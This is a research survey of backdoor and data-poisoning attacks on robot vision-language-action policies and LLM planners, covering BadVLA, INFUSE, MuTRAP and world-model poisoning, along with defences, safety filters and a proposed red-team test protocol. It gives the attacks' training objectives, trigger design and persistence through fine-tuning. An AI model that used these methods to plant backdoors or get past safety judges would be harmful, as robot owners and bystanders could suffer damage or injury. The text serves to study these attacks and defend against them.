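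An attacker does not need a robot, because the attack reuses existing footage. LeRobot, the open platform used in the study, had about 22,900 episodes of community data, so 1% would be roughly 230 episodes. The attack could take far fewer if it depends on the number of poisoned episodes rather than their share. Bühler and Schutera cite a similar result for language models, where 250 poisoned samples were enough for models of very different sizes, but they did not test larger robot datasets.

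### Training a robot to do the attacker's task

The smolVLA attack only had to teach the robot one arm position. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (November 2026), Huang and colleagues tried to make a physical arm complete a task other than the one it was given. They trained π0.5 on four tasks, with 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations of each. The poisoned demonstrations added a blue cup to the scene, and the arm put it on a white plate whatever the instruction said.

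With the blue cup present, the robot reached the attacker's goal in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%) and failed the user's task in 72 (90%). Without the cup, it completed the user's task in 48 of 80 (60%), compared with 62.5% for a model trained on clean data. The 90% figure therefore includes many failures that would have happened anyway. The 46 completed attacks are better evidence that the attack worked, because an ordinary failure is unlikely to end with a blue cup standing on a plate. On the hardest task, which had two steps, the robot did what the user wanted in 30% of trials without the cup and what the attacker wanted in 70% of trials with it, because the attacker's task was easier.

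Two demonstrations were enough partly because the attacker also controlled the training. Huang and colleagues first used the model's weights to compute a texture, size and position for the trigger object that would draw the model's attention and encourage the target actions. They then trained one set of added weights on clean recordings and another on poisoned ones, and merged both into one model at the end. In ordinary training, updates from the two kinds of recording conflicted 68% of the time, and the clean updates tended to override the poisoned ones because there were far more clean recordings. Their method reduced the conflicts to 38%.

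In simulation, with 1% of the data poisoned, this method reached the attacker's goal in 78.2% of runs across four VLAs. The better of two earlier methods, GoBA and BackdoorVLA, averaged 15.5%. The earlier attacks almost always made the arm approach the trigger object, but the arm often failed to carry the object and place it stably. In one set of tasks, GoBA made the robot fail 94.2% of the user's tasks but complete the attacker's only 35.6% of the time.

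An attacker who can only contribute recordings could not use the special training. On one LIBERO suite, the computed trigger without that training, using a single shared set of added weights, still reached the goal in 68.8% of runs, compared with 86.4% for the full method. The special training with an ordinary trigger reached it in 20.4%. The trigger's design therefore mattered more than the special training, and an attacker could design a trigger using a model's public weights. However, the 68.8% may depend on other parts of the researchers' training procedure.

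### Backdoors in the base model

Most users download a base VLA and fine-tune it on their own recordings rather than train one from scratch. An attacker who publishes a backdoored base model can therefore reach many robots if the backdoor survives fine-tuning.

*BadVLA* (2025), an early backdoor method for VLAs, needs no false demonstrations. Its attacker trains the model for the victim, as an outside training service would. The first stage changes the part of the network that processes images, f, to minimise

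average of |f(x) − f₀(x)|² − α × |f(x with trigger) − f(x)|²,

where x is an ordinary input, f₀ is the original network and α balances the two terms. The first term keeps the features of ordinary images as they were, and the second pushes the features of triggered images far away. The similarity between the two fell from 0.98 to 0.21. The second stage freezes the image-processing part and trains the rest on clean data. The rest of the network never learns what to do with the displaced features, so when the trigger appears, the arm starts normally, drifts off course and fails. Average attack success on LIBERO was between 96% and 98% for a pixel block, a red mug and a red stick. The attack is untargeted.

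*BadVLA* reports that the backdoor mostly survived fine-tuning on other tasks, with attack success between 71% and 100%. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, found that it persisted much less, with average attack success of 31.7% on LIBERO after clean fine-tuning. BadVLA stores its backdoor in the image-processing part of the model, so the results may differ because the two tests retrained different amounts of that part.

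Zhou and colleagues' method, INFUSE, first identifies the parts of a model that fine-tuning barely changes. They fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of tasks and measured how much each part's weights and internal signals changed. The image encoder and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce actions and read joint positions. They then trained only the stable parts on poisoned demonstrations, with a blue mug as the trigger, and froze the rest, so a user's later fine-tuning mostly changes parts that don't contain the backdoor.

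After clean fine-tuning, INFUSE's attack success rate was 95.3% for OpenVLA and 85.9% for π0.5 on LIBERO, 91.7% for SpatialVLA in the simulator SimplerEnv, and 79.8% on a physical Franka arm. The rate depended mostly on which parts of the model the attacker trained on the poisoned data. For OpenVLA, it was 42.2% after fine-tuning when the attacker had trained all parts, and 10.8% when the attacker had trained only the parts that change most during fine-tuning.

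These percentages don't show how often the robot did what the attacker wanted. Zhou and colleagues use the same measure as *BadVLA*:

attack success = (1 − triggered success / clean model's triggered success) × (untriggered success / clean model's untriggered success).

"Success" on the right-hand side means completing the user's task. On the Franka arm, the clean model put an object in a box in 18% of trials, with or without the mug. The poisoned model did so in 18% of trials without the mug and 2% with it, so its attack success was (1 − 2/18) × (18/18), or 88.9%. Across the three physical tasks, the mug reduced average task success from 28.3% to 5.3%. The mug clearly had an effect, but the robot failed most trials even without it.

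### Compared with altering the context

| | Altered context | Altered training recordings | Altered base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The recording, archive or history that the robot reads | A way into the training set, and sometimes control of the training | Control of the model before release |
| Cost | Possibly one ordinary recording | Two to five recordings per task in small studies | A training run on a large model |
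| Needed when the robot acts | Usually nothing more | The trigger | The trigger |
| Persistence | While the material or a copy stays in use | Until retraining removes it | Often through the user's own fine-tuning |
| Removal | Delete the material and its copies | Remove the recordings and retrain from clean weights | Replace the model |

The division is not perfect. The Contextual Backdoor Attack, for example, puts a trigger into worked examples without changing any weights. For a demonstration-prompted robot, though, altering the context is usually easier and takes effect at once. Poisoning the training data makes more sense for an attacker who will never have access to the victim's files, or who wants to affect many robots.

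Further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored OpenVLA-OFT model on clean recordings for 5,000 steps. The attack's success rate fell only from 86.4% to 73.4%, while success on normal tasks fell from 95.2% to 90.2%. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned with increasing amounts of clean data, and the attack still worked in three or four of five runs. In contrast, *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) reports that 500 steps of fine-tuning removed a backdoor from language models with up to 6 billion parameters. Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor seems to depend on where the backdoor is and how the attacker planted it.

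Evidence from software agents suggests that the effects of poisoning can persist through much longer training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the text used to pretrain language models, then turned the models into command-line agents through three stages of clean training. For 92.7% of requests containing a certain kind of file path, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. The rate was 13.1% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters).

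Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose generally worked better than example conversations that demonstrated it. The study did not include robots. The attack was not small in absolute terms, since 0.1% of the training text was about 100 million tokens.

### Safe recordings that produce unsafe training data

Recordings are expensive, so some developers use a world model to generate more. They give it a starting image and an instruction, and it produces a video of a robot doing the task. A network called an inverse dynamics model then estimates which actions lead from one frame to the next. A policy can train on the video and estimated actions as if they were a real demonstration.

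*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, from June 2026, describes how a supplier of recordings could exploit this step. The supplied recordings show safe behaviour and would produce a safe policy if the developer trained on them directly. The supplier changes the pixels slightly, to minimise

distance between S(altered image, safe instruction) and S(original image, dangerous instruction),

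where S is the world model's internal encoding of how the instruction applies to the image. The developer asks for a toy train in a gift box, and the world model generates a video of the arm packing a bomb. If the altered images also contain a trigger object, a policy trained on the videos could learn to behave dangerously only when it sees that object.

The researchers tested nine dangerous objects, with 20 generated videos for each object and condition. When the instruction was vague and the camera angle was slightly unfamiliar to the world model, an average of 42% of the videos showed the dangerous task. A specific instruction reduced this to 26%. With a familiar camera angle, the averages were 15% for vague instructions and 4% for specific ones. Without an attack, the averages were about 1% or less. A developer can write specific instructions, but the supplier chooses the scene and the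 camera angle. The world model's built-in guardrail did not stop the attacks, and it allowed a plain request to pick up a handgun.

The attack has not yet produced a backdoored VLA. Objects in the generated videos sometimes appeared from nowhere, and the inverse dynamics model could not label the new scenes reliably. The full attack worked only on a simple simulated agent that learns by reinforcement to move around a wall. The researchers altered 5% of its starting images so that the world model's predictions became incoherent unless the agent took one particular action. The agent learned to take that action whenever the trigger was visible, and it solved the task normally otherwise. Attacking a second world model, r2Dreamer, was harder and required an extra method and 25% poisoning. Both attacks require access to the world model's weights, which is realistic when developers use a public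 model.

### Could a demonstration be the trigger?

The triggers described so far are words, objects or details of the scene. A demonstration-prompted policy also takes a recording as input, so an attacker might train it to respond to a trigger in the recording itself. The kitchen robot would follow normal recordings correctly, but if the demonstrator tapped the cup twice before putting it in the cupboard, the robot would put its own cup in the bin.

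Such an attack would be harder to notice than a swapped file, because the owner would see a recording of the correct task. Five searches of preprints in late 2026 found no test of this attack on a robot policy prompted with demonstrations.

Related attacks make it plausible that poisoned training data could teach a policy to treat a demonstration as a trigger. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (2023) trains a language model so that the wording of the prompt is the trigger. In *BACKDOORL* (2021), a game-playing agent learns from poisoned trajectories to lose after its opponent makes certain moves. *TrojanTO* (2025) attacks policies that read a recent trajectory as context, which is closer to a demonstration prompt, but its trigger is a change to a single state. Obidov and colleagues used a sequence of a robot's own moves as a trigger, but they planted the rule through a written instruction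 rather than through training.

Behavior Prompting Policy trains on pairs of recordings from the same group, which the attacker could exploit. If a group contained one recording of a tapped cup going into the cupboard and several of cups going into the bin, training would pair the tapped-cup prompt with runs that end at the bin. The attacker would probably need several such groups, because with only one the policy might memorise the recording without learning that the taps matter. This would be difficult for an attacker who could contribute recordings but not decide how developers group them.

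Two taps at the start of the recording might also have little influence by the time the robot is ready to put the cup down, because the policy relies mostly on the part of the recording that matches the current scene. A feature visible throughout the recording, such as a coloured cloth on the counter, would avoid that problem. *BadDreamer* (2026) similarly puts its standard trigger in all four frames that a driving world model reads.

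## Defences from the recording to the motor

Someone makes or downloads a recording, a system stores and selects it, a policy or planner turns it into actions, and a controller sends those actions to the motors. A defender can add a check at each stage, but the available information changes. When a file arrives, the robot can check who supplied it. Once the recording has become motor commands, the robot can measure speeds, forces and distances, but it can't tell from these who wanted the movement or why.

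### Checking where a recording came from

A digital signature lets the robot detect a swapped file. The owner's phone computes a short fingerprint of the recording and signs it with a secret key. The robot uses a matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and that the fingerprint fits the file. Changing a single pixel changes the fingerprint, so an attacker without the key can't edit or replace the recording unnoticed. The check takes very little time and doesn't affect how well the robot performs. Most of the work is in managing keys, because every phone, handheld gripper and recording app needs one, and somebody has to cancel the key of a lost phone.

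A signature proves who supplied a recording but doesn't prove that the recording is safe. If a printed patch lay on the counter while the owner was filming, the phone signs the patch along with everything else. An attacker who can rename files can also misuse a genuine recording. If the owner once recorded a chipped cup going into the bin, the attacker could relabel that recording "cup in cupboard", and the signature on the video would still be valid. The signature should therefore cover the label, the date and the intended robot as well as the video.

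Signature checks can't be trusted if an attacker has altered the software that performs them. Gong and colleagues cite a trojanised copy of SROS2, a set of security tools for the robot software ROS 2, as an attack on the robot software supply chain.

Write permissions limit who can add or change recordings. A policy only needs to read its library while it works, so a defender can deny it write access. Robots that save their own runs can put them in a separate folder until a person approves them. Keeping a separate archive for each user would block attacks like MINJA, in which an ordinary user poisons a memory that everyone shares. But the robot would learn more slowly, and members of a household couldn't automatically reuse each other's recordings. Permissions also don't help if an authorised person adds a bad recording.

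A third measure is to keep untrusted video apart from trusted instructions. Developers of language-model agents can mark a web page as data and the user's request as an instruction, although the model may still obey text on the page. This separation is harder for a policy such as Behavior Prompting Policy (BPP), because the recording is itself the instruction. The system therefore has to decide which recordings to trust before they reach the network. For example, it could accept anyone's video of folding a towel but require the owner's signature on any recording that involves a knife, the stove or the bin.

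### Comparing several demonstrations

If the robot has several demonstrations of the same task, it can look for one that disagrees with the rest. Suppose five demonstrations put the cup 10, 10.2, 9.9, 10.1 and 30 centimetres from the edge of a shelf. The mean is 14.04, so the one false value moves the target by about four centimetres. The median, the middle value after sorting, is 10.1. With two false values out of five, the median still falls within the range of the genuine values, but an attacker who controls three can set them all to 30 and make the median 30.

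A defence that compares demonstrations with each other cannot work when there is only one. This is a serious problem for systems such as BPP, GEN-1.5 and S1, because their main attraction is that one recording can be enough. Requiring five would remove much of that convenience, and comparing them would add little protection if all five came from the same compromised phone.

Oh, Salcedo-Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Instant Policy*, used a related idea to deal with a language model's mistakes. They built on Keypoint Action Tokens, which converts demonstrations into text so that an ordinary language model (here GPT-4o) can write a path for the robot's gripper. The model occasionally writes a path very different from the demonstrations. Robust Instant Policy (RIP) therefore asks for five paths and combines them, using a Student's t-distribution at each moment of the movement. Up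 to a constant, the distribution gives a position a the probability density

(1/σ) × [1 + (a − μ)² / (νσ²)]^(−(ν+1)/2),

where μ is the centre, σ the spread, and ν controls how much the method tolerates outliers. RIP trains a small network to find the μ and σ that make the five paths most likely, then follows μ.

With a normal distribution, the penalty for a value grows with the square of its distance from the centre, so one extreme value pulls the centre strongly towards it. The penalty under a t-distribution grows only logarithmically. With RIP's setting of ν = 1.5, the best fit to the five shelf positions is centred at about 10.05, close to where it would be without the value of 30.

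Oh and colleagues tested RIP on five simulated and five physical tasks, using ten demonstrations per task. Its average success rate was 80%, compared with 54% for Keypoint Action Tokens alone and 64% for a version of RIP that used a normal distribution. In one attempt to push a cube, a single bad path pulled the normal-distribution average 14 centimetres away from RIP's path, and the robot missed the cube. Combining two paths gave little or no improvement over using one, and performance levelled off at five paths.

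These tests covered the model's own errors and did not include an attacker. RIP would probably not stop a poisoned demonstration, because all five paths come from the same set of demonstrations. If the recordings show a cup going into the bin, all five paths will lead to the bin, and the t-distribution will fit them closely.

The system could instead gain some protection by dividing ten demonstrations into five pairs and generating one path from each pair. One poisoned recording could then corrupt only one path. An attacker would need to corrupt three of the five paths, which might take just three recordings if they fell in different pairs. Each path would also depend on two demonstrations instead of ten, so it would probably be less accurate. Oh and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

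RIP also assumes that there is one right way to do the task. If some demonstrators pass to the left of a vase and others to the right, RIP may discard a good path because it looks for a single consistent one. It does not identify which paths are bad, so it can't alert the owner. It requires five model queries, which can run at the same time, and 40,000 to 100,000 training steps for the small network. The robot plans from one image taken at the start, so it can't use RIP to correct its path as it moves.

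Other screening methods target particular kinds of corruption. MEMSAD rejects stored records that resemble recent requests too closely, and adversarial training taught the Decision-Pretrained Transformer to discount some false rewards. Retraining the image encoder can reduce the effect of printed patches. *VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports that this retraining raised success on physical robots under patch attack from 23.0% to 67.4%, with the attacker assumed to know the defence. None of these methods would flag a clean, ordinary recording of the wrong task.

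### Comparing the recording with the instruction

A written instruction gives the robot a second description of the task to check against the recording. Before the robot moves, a vision-language model could identify from the recording which object moved and where it ended up. If the owner asked for the cup to go in the cupboard and the recording ends with it at the bin, the robot can stop and ask. An attacker would then have to alter both inputs, or alter the video so that the checking model and the policy interpret it differently.

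The check takes about one model call per recording and doesn't slow the movement, but users of a policy like BPP would have to write a sentence just for the check.

The recording and the instruction don't need to match in every detail, since people record demonstrations partly to show what is hard to put into words. The instruction can also clarify the recording because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, the same actions in a cluttered scene may fit several goals. Someone who moves a cup from the table to a shelf could be clearing the table or storing the cup, and the difference matters when the next object is a plate.

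A reasonable rule is that a demonstration may add whatever the instruction leaves open, such as the grip, the route or the order of the steps, but should not silently change an object, destination or recipient that the instruction names. If the owner says "put the cup in the cupboard", the recording can show which shelf to use but can't send the cup to the bin. "Put the cup away" is harder because the recording has to supply the destination. The robot then needs other trusted information, such as a household rule that cups don't go in the bin, or has to ask the owner.

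Sometimes a demonstration should override the instruction. For example, the owner may have reorganised the kitchen, so a saved instruction names the old cupboard while a new recording shows the right drawer. The robot could accept the change if the recording is newer than the instruction and someone authorised to change the task has signed it and confirms the new destination. An unsigned web video should not override anything. The confirmation request should state the consequence, such as that cups will now go in the bin, because a general request to approve a new recording would give the owner nothing to check. If the robot asked often, people would still learn to approve requests without reading them.

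### MuTRAP and the plan

A language-model planner writes its plan before the robot moves, so another model can check the plan for harmful steps. *PROTEA* uses this approach to defend against attacks such as MuTRAP, which several of the PROTEA researchers also developed.

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025; accepted for the robotics conference IROS 2026) describes an attack on planners that use soft prompts. A soft prompt is a short series of trained vectors (64 in this study) that developers place before each request to adapt a large model to one robot's tasks. The model stays on a server with its weights frozen. The attacker supplies the soft prompt's training data or takes part in its training, and plants a backdoor that makes the model produce a harmful plan whenever a request contains a certain made-up word.

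MuTRAP can plant many such trigger words in one soft prompt, so the attack still works if the victim discovers and blocks one of them. It first trains a probability distribution over possible trigger words, favouring words that lead the model to the harmful plan. It then draws several triggers from that distribution and trains the soft prompt on clean and poisoned examples together:

minimise (error on clean requests) + (error on triggered requests, compared with the harmful plan).

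With two triggers, the attack's success rate was 97.3% to 100% across seven models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. These rates include partial credit. If the harmful plan is to find a knife, grab it and cut a hand, a plan with only the first two steps counts as two-thirds of a success. Partial credit can't change rates this high by much.

The choice of triggers mattered more when there were many of them. With 20 triggers chosen by older methods, the worst one worked 84.7% of the time, and unrelated words in the same position set off the attack 40.3% of the time. With MuTRAP's triggers, the figures were 98.1% and 1.6%, so a victim is unlikely to discover the backdoor by accident.

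Ordinary tests would not reveal it either. On six household tasks in the simulator VirtualHome, all five models tested had a slightly higher average success rate on normal requests after the attack. Al Nahian and colleagues also ran a harmful plan on a physical arm with a toy knife and a toy hand. This showed that a robot can carry out such a plan, but they reported no success rate. They discuss possible defences without testing any.

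Removing this backdoor should be fairly simple once somebody finds it, because it is in the soft prompt and the server's model is clean. The developer can delete the soft prompt and train another on trusted data.

### PROTEA's step-by-step judge

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a safety judge. Household plans can be hard to judge because steps that look harmless separately may be harmful in sequence. In one example, the robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with unrelated chores in between.

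PROTEA first removes from the description of the room any objects that the plan doesn't use. The judge then reads one step at a time, along with the current state of the room and the steps so far. If it approves the step, a second call to the model updates the state, for example by recording that the cup now contains bleach. If the judge finds a step harmful, the robot stops and makes a new plan. A plan of 30 safe steps takes about 60 model calls, compared with one call if the judge reads the whole plan at once.

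The team built the test dataset, HarmPlan, by inserting 91 handmade harmful behaviours into 750 harmless VirtualHome plans. The harmful steps are consecutive in the easy cases, two to four steps apart in the medium ones and at least five apart in the hard ones.

The table compares PROTEA with a judge that reads the complete plan and room description in one call. Precision is the share of flagged plans that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flags.

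| Judge model | One call: precision | One call: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these three models, checking each step separately produced more false alarms without catching more harmful plans. The judges treated steps such as walking towards a bin as suspicious before anything harmful had happened. PROTEA helped three other models, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Phi-4, which had caught only 78.7%, 53.2% and 50.7% of harmful plans in a single call. Altaweel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method to suit the judge. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

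False alarms would be a bigger problem in a home than in a dataset with many harmful plans. Suppose a judge flags 95% of harmful plans and 5% of harmless ones, and one plan in 1,000 is harmful. The judge would raise about 53 false alarms for every harmful plan it caught, and the owner might well switch it off.

The judges had the most trouble detecting the loss of important items, such as keys, wallets and phones thrown in the bin. PROTEA improved detection of these losses for the three weaker models, but recall stayed lower than for fires or poisoning. This category is the closest to the case of the kitchen robot's cup. HarmPlan treats throwing away clean towels as wasteful but harmless, and counts flagging it as an error. By that standard, a judge could be right to approve a plan that puts a clean cup in the bin. A judge needs to know what the owner asked for, because throwing a cup away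 is harmful only if the owner wanted to keep it.

PROTEA's tests included neither plans produced by MuTRAP nor an attacker who knew about the judge. A plan that openly includes cutting a hand should be easy to catch, but MuTRAP's attacker could choose a less obvious goal. In PROTEA's robot demonstration, the arm threw away a box containing medicine while preparing to serve coffee, and only the earlier steps revealed what was in it.

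The judge also needs a written plan and an accurate description of the room, and BPP produces neither. Developers could ask another model to write a plan from the recording, but the judge would only check that model's interpretation, and the policy might do something else. The judge would also miss harmful code behind an innocent function name, as in the Contextual Backdoor Attack.

### Speed, force and distance

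Limits on movement work with any policy because they apply to its output. If the policy outputs a hand speed of 0.8 metres per second and the limit is 0.25, the controller slows the hand to the limit. An arm's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so this cuts the energy by about 90%. A force limit stops the arm when it pushes too hard, and a workspace limit keeps the hand inside a permitted region. These limits slow the robot and may prevent it from opening a stiff drawer or reaching a high shelf.

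A control barrier function handles obstacles more flexibly. Engineers define a function h of the robot's situation x that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the boundary. Here, h can be the distance in metres between the hand and a vase. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

rate of change of h(x) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(h) = 10h, the hand can approach the vase at up to 0.5 metres per second from 5 centimetres away, but at only 0.1 metres per second from 1 centimetre away. At zero distance, it can't move any closer. The distance can shrink no faster than e^(−10t), so in theory the hand never reaches the vase. When the policy requests a forbidden action, the filter replaces it with the closest permitted one.

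In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added such a filter, AEGIS, to the VLA π0.5. A vision-language model reads the instruction and identifies the object most likely to be in the way. A detector and depth cameras locate that object. The system then encloses the object and the robot's hand in separate ellipsoids (stretched spheres), and h measures the gap between them.

In 1,600 simulated runs with obstacles, the filter raised the share without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the robot knocked over fewer things that would then block its way. The filter's calculation took 0.356 milliseconds per step, less than 2% of each control cycle. But on long tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Avoiding an obstacle can take the arm to positions that were rare in the policy's training data, and the policy may be unable to continue the task from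 there.

Hu and colleagues prove that the hand will not hit the obstacle if the system has identified it correctly and the ellipsoids fully enclose both. The robot still collided in 31.1% of runs, because the system sometimes chose the wrong obstacle or misjudged its position or size, and because the rest of the arm had no protection. The tests did not include an attacker, but a patch that hid an obstacle from the detector could probably defeat the filter without invalidating the proof.

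Tests with attackers give more reason for caution. *Not an Accident* (2026) reports successful attacks in simulation against every humanoid robot safety filter it evaluated.

Another design makes the filter depend on the policy's choice of object. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, found that a few attention heads inside a VLA reliably indicate which object the policy is about to approach. Their filter treats that object as the target and everything else as an obstacle, so it needs no separate vision-language model. But if an attacker has redirected the policy to the wrong object, the filter would treat that object as the target and protect the robot's route to it.

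A policy can choose the wrong object without any change to its software. *RedVLA* (2026) describes tests of π0 and π0.5 on physical Franka arms, which succeeded over 90% of the time on three ordinary tasks. The researchers then laid a knife on the object the robot was supposed to pick up and put cups along its path. The robot behaved unsafely in more than 80% of trials, and it grasped the knife in two of the three tasks. Park and colleagues' filter might have treated the knife as the target in those cases.

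### Training a policy to avoid hazards

Developers can also make safety part of a policy's training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, give the policy a reward for completing its task and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward whose average cost stays below a limit. In simplified form, with one type of cost, it solves

minimise over policies, maximise over λ ≥ 0: −(average reward) + λ × (average cost − limit).

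λ grows while the cost is above the limit, which increases the penalty for unsafe behaviour, and shrinks once the cost falls below it, so that training concentrates on the task again.

The training takes place in simulated homes, where a robot has to find objects and pick them up. As *Vision-Language-Action Safety* points out, collecting such feedback from physical robots is expensive, and their mistakes can do real damage. The costs assigned in training cover five kinds of hazard: getting stuck in tight corners, hitting obstacles that have gone out of view, damaging fragile items nearby, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove.

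Compared with FLaRe, an earlier method that trained only for task success, SafeVLA reduced the total safety cost by 83.58% and completed slightly more tasks. On the hardest task, finding an object and then picking it up, the average cost fell from 43.4 to 8.1 per run. Each unsafe step usually counts as one, so the robot still took about eight unsafe steps per run. SafeVLA limits the average cost, so individual runs can be much worse. *ShieldVLA* (2026), a later method, estimates which situations the robot can still recover from. It trains the robot to pursue the task only in those situations and otherwise to return to safety. It reduced safety cost by 57% on average, and its task success rate was 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's.

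Neither result shows that safety training withstands an attacker. The clearest evidence against relying on it comes from smaller controllers for simulated cars and drones. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) studies an attacker who learns from recordings of a controller and then alters the controller's observations. On one driving task, an ordinary controller had a safety cost of 48 under random noise. Adversarially trained versions had costs of 0.1 to 15 under the same noise, but 65 to 72 under the attack.

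The same work also tested adding noise and random behaviour to the recordings before the attacker could learn from them. This weakened the attack on one drone task but strengthened it by up to 25 times on another. Where it helped, it also made the recordings much less useful for honest imitation. It may therefore be worth restricting who can read recordings, as well as who can change them.

### A gentle movement of the wrong object

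Suppose the kitchen robot has all of these limits on its movements, and an attacker has swapped the cupboard recording for the bin recording. The numbers below are hypothetical.

| Check | Limit | Cup into cupboard | Cup into bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest hand speed | 0.25 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| Largest contact force | 20 N | 8 N | 6 N |
| Hand stays in the workspace | Required | Yes | Yes |
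| Smallest distance to an obstacle | Above 0 cm | 4 cm | 7 cm |
| Cost from SafeVLA's five hazards | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The movement into the bin passes every check and even leaves more room around obstacles. Tightening the limits wouldn't help, because the robot could throw the cup away more slowly and with less force. Adding more checks of this kind wouldn't help much either, because none of them tests whether the cup is supposed to go in the bin, so they all miss the same attack. Three checks that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss only 0.8% if their misses were independent, which they aren't here.

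A control barrier function could enforce a rule about the destination. For example, h could be the distance between a held cup and the bin, minus 20 centimetres, so that the robot could never bring a cup within 20 centimetres of the bin. The owner would have to set the rule through a channel that the recording can't change, and the robot would have to recognise the cup correctly. The rule would also prevent the robot from throwing away a broken cup unless the owner made an exception.

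A less restrictive rule would have the robot put anything that isn't obviously rubbish in a tray for the owner to empty. The altered recording might still make the robot put the cup in the wrong place, but the owner could retrieve it.

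## Testing a policy before it moves in the physical world

Limits on speed and force won't stop a robot from putting a cup in the bin instead of the cupboard, so a developer has to find out before release how far a recording can push a policy towards the wrong goal. Watching the robot succeed is weak evidence of how much the recording influences it. If the kitchen robot sees a recording of a cup going into the cupboard and then puts the cup there, it may have followed the recording, or it may put every cup in the cupboard regardless.

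### Changing only the demonstration

A more informative test changes only the recording and keeps the scene, the network's weights and the random numbers fixed. The version proposed below is built from published controls, most of which were meant to measure learning rather than security. The 2026 survey of in-context learning for robots recommends comparing the correct demonstration with no demonstration, and with a demonstration of a different task that is possible in the same scene. The last three rows adapt attacks that researchers have tried on other inputs. A tray replaces the bin to make the attacker's goal harmless.

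| Condition | Recording | Instruction | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | None | "Move the cup" | What the robot does from habit |
| Correct | Cup into cupboard | "Move the cup" | Whether it can do the intended task |
| Another task | Cup onto tray | "Move the cup" | Whether it follows a change of task |
| Conflict | Cup onto tray | "Put the cup in the cupboard" | Which input decides |
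| One altered step | Cupboard recording, with the final placement moved to the tray | "Put the cup in the cupboard" | Whether a partial change is enough |
| Adaptive attack | Recording optimised to send the cup to the tray while appearing to show the cupboard | "Put the cup in the cupboard" | The worst case the attacker can find |

The tests should also pair the correct recording with the cupboard instruction, as a baseline for the last three rows. Behavior Prompting Policy (BPP) takes no instruction as input, so for BPP the conflict row can only test any check the system applies before the recording reaches the policy.

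Many policies generate their actions from random numbers, so two runs of the same scene can end differently. Reusing the same random numbers removes most of that variation. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of safe manipulation, froze 1,000 simulated scenes so that every policy started from identical states, and ran each scene with three random seeds. Small differences in rendering remained. The developer also has to clear the robot's history and saved episodes between runs, since resetting the scene leaves them in memory.

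The row without a demonstration shows whether the scene is useful for the test. If the cup reaches the cupboard just as often without a recording, habit alone may explain the robot's success. The survey cites LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that gives VLAs a different but feasible instruction in a familiar layout. The models often performed the task associated with the scene instead. Scenes that allow several tasks, like those in LIBERO-Gen, make this problem easier to detect.

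The robot's success rate in the row with another task is a rough upper limit on how often an attack can succeed. If the robot gets the cup onto the tray in only half the scenes when the owner wants it there, a low redirection rate may reflect a lack of skill rather than resistance to the attack. Puthumanaillam and colleagues therefore counted only episodes in which the robot could complete both tasks. A developer could report the redirection rate for those episodes alongside the rate for all scenes.

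A test that alters one step of the demonstration needs a control, because any edit may disturb the policy. The control could show a different person making the same final movement into the cupboard. If that causes as many failures as moving the placement to the tray, the policy is sensitive to edits in general. Altering the approach, the grasp and the placement in separate runs would also help show whether BPP uses its prompt as a series of sub-goals. If it does, each change should matter mainly when the robot reaches that part of the task.

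The adaptive attacker should know the defences and have a stated budget, such as how much each pixel may change and how many practice runs are allowed. The developer should test several budgets, because the patch attack DRIFT went from almost harmless to almost always successful when its pixel limit doubled. The attacker should practise on one set of scenes, and the developer should measure the result on another.

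### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Clean success | Share of runs with the correct recording in which the cup reaches the cupboard |
| Task failure | Share of attacked runs in which it does not |
| Targeted success | Share of attacked runs in which the cup ends up on the tray |
| Unwanted activation | Share of runs with no attack, or without the full trigger, in which the cup ends up on the tray |
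| Safety violations | Share of runs that break a stated safety rule, whether or not the task succeeds |
| Stops and questions | Share of runs in which the robot stops or asks, counted separately with and without an attack |

An attack can redirect a robot more often without raising the task failure rate. Suppose an attack makes 80 of 100 runs fail. In 40 of them the robot puts the cup on the tray, as the attacker intended, and in the other 40 it drops the cup on the way there. If the developer then fits a better gripper and the robot stops dropping cups, all 80 end up on the tray. The failure rate is still 80%, but the targeted success rate has risen from 40% to 80%.

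Unwanted activation matters most for backdoors that need more than one trigger, because one of those triggers may be common in ordinary use. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) reports how often a partial trigger activates the backdoor in a VLA, along with attack success and clean task completion. For a demonstration-prompted robot, the equivalent would be putting the cup on the tray after a harmless recording that shares a background with the malicious one.

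Tests should score safety separately because a robot can do the right task dangerously. Peng and colleagues wrote safety rules for each of their 200 household tasks, such as closing a jar before lifting it, and a program checked the simulator's state against these rules at every step. Among the VLAs they had fine-tuned, 6% to 21% of successful runs broke a rule.

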